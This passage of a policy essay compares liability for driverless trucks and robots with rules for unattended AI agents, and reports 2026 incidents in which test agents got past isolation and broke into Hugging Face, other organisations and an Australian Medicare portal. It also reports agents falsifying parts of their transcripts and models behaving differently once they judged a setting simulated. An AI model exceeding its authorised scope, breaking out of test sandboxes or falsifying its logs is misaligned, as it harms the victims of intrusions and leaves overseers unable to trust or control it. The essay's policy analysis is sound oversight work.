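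For delivery robots, Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes § 28-1228* (2026) sets the same $100,000 minimum as Florida and Texas.

A company can owe more than these minimums. A large company can pay the rest of a judgment itself, but a start-up may own little except its robots. The minimum therefore matters most for people hurt by the companies with the least money, so it makes little sense to set it low to help new companies start.

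### One crash and four possible defendants

Suppose a truck with an empty cab is driving from Dallas to Houston at night when it meets cones across its lane. It requests guidance, and a remote worker wrongly confirms that it may continue. The software accepts the answer and is slow to detect the stopped traffic ahead. When the truck brakes, a faulty valve delays the brakes and worn linings weaken them. The truck hits the last car in the queue and badly injures the motorist.

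| Party | What went wrong | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|
| Truck maker | The brake valve was defective when the truck left the factory | Product liability |
| Software company | The ADS accepted unsafe advice and detected the traffic late | Product liability for the design; negligence if testing was inadequate |
| Carrier (the trucking company) | It sent the truck out with worn brakes | Negligence, since federal rules make it responsible for maintenance |
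| Remote worker | The worker misread the cones | Negligence, though the employer would normally have to pay |

The motorist would probably sue all four and let them dispute who was at fault. Suppose a Texas jury sets the damages at $3 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault ($1.8 million) to the software company, which employs the remote worker, 25 percent ($750,000) to the carrier and 15 percent ($450,000) to the truck maker. In Texas, a defendant with more than half the fault can be made to pay all the damages, so the motorist could collect the full $3 million from the software company and leave it to try to recover the others' shares.

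If the jury instead puts 45 percent on the software company, 35 percent on the carrier and 20 percent on the truck maker, the motorist has to collect each share separately. The carrier owes $1.05 million, and if it has only the minimum insurance and no other money, $300,000 goes unpaid. With a human driver, the carrier would usually have been liable for the driving as well as the brakes. Dividing the driver's work among several companies can therefore leave an injured person worse off, even when all of them are at fault.

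One company may fill several of these roles, and contracts between companies may determine who reimburses whom. Criminal charges would be unlikely unless someone had knowingly ignored the danger. The remote worker would be the easiest person to charge, for the same reason that Vasquez was, although the worker never touched the brakes and may have had only a few seconds of video to judge from.

### Losing permission to drive

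A state can restrict a permit before anyone is hurt, which a civil claim can't do. California did this to Waymo in November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone. The DMV still barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections.

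Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless trips there, it must show that its vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It also restricted its freeway service in other markets while it reviewed its performance.

This suits a software fault better than a fine or prosecution would. It stops the whole fleet from doing the kind of driving in which the fault appeared, while the rest of the service continues. It also gives Waymo a clear financial reason to fix the problem. But it does nothing for anyone already injured, and it works only where a state has this power and is willing to use it. The Texas DMV could not have acted as quickly.

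### Britain's answer

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the main duties before any crash. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, while a licensed operator oversees journeys when nobody on board could take over. When an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

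A person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle is immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. This immunity removes much of the risk of a moral crumple zone, but it wouldn't have protected someone in Vasquez's position. She was testing a car, and in British trials the safety driver remains responsible for the driving.

The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information the government requires. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The penalties are heavier when the false or missing information is linked to a death or serious injury. Managers can also be personally liable. This is easier to justify than blaming a remote assistant, because a manager can check a report before it goes out.

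The omission in Cruise's written report is the sort these offences cover. The heavier penalty probably wouldn't have applied, because the woman was already hurt when Cruise filed the report. That penalty is meant more for a company that hides a known fault to get its vehicles approved, when the fault later injures someone. American prosecutors can bring a similar charge, as they did against Cruise, but they have to use a general law on false records.

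The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 may be more useful to the injured person. Under it, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays people hurt in a crash that the vehicle caused while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The motorist in the Texas example would claim against a single insurer, which would then have to argue with the truck maker and the software company about the valve and the cones.

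## Which of these rules would work for AI agents that run unattended?

An AI agent is like a vehicle with an empty cab when no user approves each step and nobody watches it work. In three sets of incidents disclosed in 2026, agents working this way broke into other organisations' computers, and most of the victims heard about it weeks or months later. Vehicle law's limits on where a machine may go, and its requirement for a way to stop the whole fleet, would carry over fairly well to agents that a company runs on its own servers. Requiring agents to identify themselves visibly would help mainly with those that already follow the rules.

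### How much agents do alone

Most AI agent runs are still short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its Claude coding agent, reports that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. By early January, the longest 0.1 percent of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Users must approve every action unless they change the settings. New users turned approval off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

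A user can turn off approval and still watch the agent. At least some experienced users were watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

The heaviest users of AI agents can't watch everything their agents do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured use of Codex, an agent made by OpenAI. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work a day, or roughly three agents around the clock. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week studied. The running times exclude batch jobs, which are started by scripts and include some of the runs that people are least likely to watch.

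By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

People often check only the result of an agent's work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 software changes that GitHub's Copilot agent proposed between August and November 2025. In 58 percent of cases, no developer sent the agent further instructions after assigning the task. Someone still had to accept or close each proposal, and developers rejected 38 percent of those made without further instructions.

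None of these studies counts the hours that agents worked with nobody watching. As with Aurora's mileage, a total of the work agents did doesn't show whether a person was present.

The seven jobs of the person on board correspond to the following for an unattended agent.

| Job | Who or what does it for an unattended agent |
|---|---|
| Being protected by the rules | The user still needs protection, since the agent can delete the user's files or spend the user's money |
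| Driving | The model chooses each step |
| Taking over when automation fails | The user or company staff, if an alert reaches them in time; sometimes the agent pauses to ask |
| Working at the roadside | Whoever changes the passwords, restores the files and contacts the owner of a damaged system; often the victim |
| Witnessing events | The log, which may record every step but be too long for anyone to read |
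| Being punishable | The company that made the agent, or the person or business that set the task |
| Sharing the risk | Nobody physically, though a user may lose work or money |

### Three sets of break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards for the tests and meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many of them had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have been trying more to find out how the test scored them than to steal the answers.

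The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and several of its passwords and keys. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into four accounts across four services in total.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and still didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the break-in began.

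OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call traced it to agents in the same kind of test but decided the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a month before that alarm, another team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

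OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. One incident exposed several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that Claude had published.

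The two victims Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and started notifying victims on July 27, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Without it, only the model could end an attack early. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from various points in the same attack, it usually continued, so the company suspects the stop was luck.

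On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

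Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, seems to have noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team later reviewed old runs and had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

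### Limits on place and task

A driverless truck may use its beacon exemption only on roads and in conditions for which its developer has validated the system. The equivalent for an agent is a list of the systems it may use and what it may do in each. For example, an agent preparing a sales report might be allowed to read the sales database but not change it or access anything else.

Anthropic ran its tests without such a list. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude could attack, and the company thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if they had. Its later experiments partly support this. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when given clues that the attack was unauthorised, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. METR found that OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even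 though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Written limits therefore need backing from software that the agent can't change. OpenAI had technical barriers, but its agents got past them by exploiting unknown flaws. Such a breach is also harder to notice than a truck leaving its approved route, which happens in public, where police can see it.

Singapore's government published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that takes much the same approach. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data from the start and to require human approval at important points. The framework is voluntary, so it mainly helps companies that already want to be careful.

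The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. The maker of such a system must design it so that a person can oversee and interrupt it, and the organisation using it must assign somebody competent to do so. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

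Even if the duties had been in force, they might not have covered these break-ins. An agent that researches medical spending isn't obviously a high-risk system. The Act also excludes most research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about which of these describes a test that accidentally reaches the internet.

Companies can limit what their agents can access without waiting for a law. Regulators could also require these limits and check that they work, much as California examines a trucking company's safety case. A government permit for each task would be impractical, because an office may give its agents hundreds of different tasks a day.

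### A name and someone to call

Florida requires every delivery robot to carry an identification number and its operator's contact details. Hugging Face had no similar information when it found agents in its systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI only by comparing their findings.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a kind of number plate for agents in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy would carry an identifier that others could check, linked to information such as who developed it and what incidents it had been involved in. In February 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do, but it mainly covers agents that a business runs on its own systems, which is the easier part of the problem. Since August 2026, the EU has also required companies to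 tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but that disclosure doesn't identify whose system it is.

Identifiers would do little against an agent that is breaking in. OpenAI's agents used other people's passwords, and an agent that does this won't necessarily present its own identifier. But if well-behaved agents carry identifiers, a website can turn away or slow down agents without them, and trace an identified agent that makes a mistake.

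Identifying agents also raises a privacy problem. A plate on a delivery robot identifies a company, but an identifier tied to each user would let websites track what that person delegates. It would be better for the identifier to name the company running the agent, and for that company to reveal the user only when the law requires it.

The Medicare breach shows that victims also need to be reachable. OpenAI took far too long to write, and its email then sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Organisations with sensitive systems could publish an emergency contact for such reports, as driverless truck companies do for the police.

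### Reports, and how many runs they come from

The Standing General Order requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them. A similar rule for agents would have had mixed results.

| Incident | From the break-in until the company knew | From then until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Claude incidents disclosed in July | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days for those it could reach |
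| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

Only the Medicare notice would have been late under a five-day rule. The longer delays mostly came before the companies knew about the incidents, because nobody had examined the logs. Someone at the scene can usually report a road crash, but a data breach may leave no visible sign. A reporting rule for agents would therefore need to require companies to look for incidents, for example by checking any run that reaches outside systems within a day or two of the run.

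Existing reporting laws are narrower. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Its definition depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes data may not qualify. The law also doesn't require the company to tell the victim. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but it is less clear whether the code covers a model that a company never releases.

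Reports are more useful if someone independent can investigate them. The Decoder describes a proposal from METR that AI companies log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outside researchers. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI is an example of such an investigation without legal powers. Three researchers spent six days on the premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response to the incident, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that no important redaction went unexplained, and its findings are unflattering to OpenAI. But the inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission.

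Logs can also be less reliable than a crash recorder. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. Companies should still keep a copy of the logs where the agent can't reach it.

Incident counts need an exposure figure, just as crash counts need mileage, and the rate depends heavily on which figure is used. In July, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. By September it had counted seven affected runs and searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which would make the rate about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower only because the wider search included much work unrelated to security tests. A regulator would need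 separate counts of runs by task, by whether the agent could reach outside systems, and by whether anyone was watching.

### Stopping the whole fleet

Nuro had to be able to take its whole fleet out of service with one order. That should be easier for agents that run on their developer's servers, since the company can cut off the model without having to bring a vehicle to a safe stop. OpenAI still needed several days. It began shutting down the tests on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had stopped all work involving that family of models. On July 29 it found another version, which was getting little use, and shut that down too. To stop every copy, a company needs an accurate list of what is running.

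A way to halt agents also requires someone willing to use it. OpenAI's staff could have halted the run on June 27 and chose not to. A rule could remove some of that discretion by requiring a pause whenever agents reach a system that isn't on their permitted list, until someone senior has reviewed the case. False alarms would interrupt useful work, but pausing a test is much less disruptive than shutting down a service that customers rely on.

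Stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave both incomplete. Level 4 vehicles have to reach a minimal risk condition, and agents that change important data need something similar, such as finishing the current record or restoring the previous version.

Nobody can stop every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. This availability also helped Hugging Face analyse the attack. When it tried to use commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the data contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

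The EU's oversight duties require a way to stop an individual high-risk system. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that procedure would be too slow for an attack that lasts a weekend. No American agency appears to have a general power to order a developer to stop its agents, in the way that California's DMV ordered Waymo to stop running its cars on freeways.

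### "The machine did it"

A trucking company can't escape a claim for worn brakes by arguing that the truck drove itself. California made a similar principle explicit for AI in AB 316 of 2025 (not the truck bill with the same number that Newsom vetoed in 2023). The law, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

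The law removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The injured party must still prove its case, and the defendant can argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it or that others share the blame. The foreseeability argument should be harder to make after the summer of 2026, at least for companies that test agents' hacking skills.

OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so responsibility is relatively easy to place. According to Fortune (2026), any liability would probably fall on the company that created them. Responsibility would be harder to place if a small business left a large developer's agent to reorder stock overnight and the agent corrupted a supplier's database. AB 316 prevents either company from blaming the agent, but it doesn't specify how a court should divide the damages between them. The business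 may be unable to pay its share, and no law appears to require insurance for agents as federal law does for trucks. Britain's rule for automated vehicles, under which the insurer pays first, would suit the supplier well.

New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

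Criminal charges would be difficult because laws against computer intrusion generally require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended these break-ins. The employees who let the test continue on June 27 could easily become moral crumple zones, taking the blame even though they may have had no say in the design of the test or its safeguards.

### Where agents stop resembling vehicles

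NHTSA could limit Nuro to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year because a factory had to build each one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments. A similar limit on agents would do little unless it covered how many run at once or how much computing power they use. Copies of an agent can also spread an error to one another. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the agents' message board while it was active.

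Borders restrict AI agents less than they restrict trucks. Aurora must put a safety driver in its trucks at the California border, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal could reach Australia without anyone's permission. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a law could bind companies that do business in the country, but would have much less effect on a developer with no customers or staff there.

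An agent has no weight or speed to limit, so it lacks safeguards that work even when the software fails. Read-only access, spending limits and backups can also reduce the damage from an error, whatever the agent was trying to do. The closest equivalent to a speed limit is a cap on actions per minute, but it has to apply to all copies of the agent together. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack. At one a minute, these would have taken almost 12 days, long enough for someone to notice. With 700 agents each taking one action a minute, the same number would take about 25 minutes.

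Testing is the hardest part of the comparison. California's million test miles provide some evidence of how a truck will drive after the permit arrives, because its software should behave in much the same way. It is less certain that an agent will behave in use as it did in testing. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal behaviour as serious as that in the Claude incidents. When Anthropic later recreated the scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show what they would do if they believed the systems were real.

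Vehicles have also behaved differently under test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. But engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. When Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5's reasoning about whether its surroundings were real was biased, it could not find a single cause. Regulators should therefore give a clean test record less weight for an agent than for a truck, and give more weight to how the agent behaves in use.

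### Should anyone run an agent unattended?

Well before agents attacked Hugging Face, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues there argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as a user hands over more control. They objected most to agents that can write and run their own code without human constraints, and preferred systems that leave some control with a person. The attack supports their warning, since no person chose the target or approved the steps.

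Requiring approval for every action would not necessarily restore that control. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of the requests they received. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But someone who has approved fifty routine actions may well approve the next without much thought, and will then be easy to blame, like the safety driver in Tempe. The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safer than it is.

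Approval also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 percent in complex ones. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so approving each step would have required people to work in shifts.

Human involvement can still be useful. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It is probably better to require approval only for the few actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a user would have to consider about one action in 125. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers' agents do, so the true share may be higher.

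An agent shouldn't decide which actions need approval, because one that mistakes a real company for a simulation will also misjudge the harm. Separate software would have to decide, and send the request to a person with the time and authority to refuse. When the Medicare agent broke in, it was before dawn in Canberra but late Thursday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where someone could have answered.
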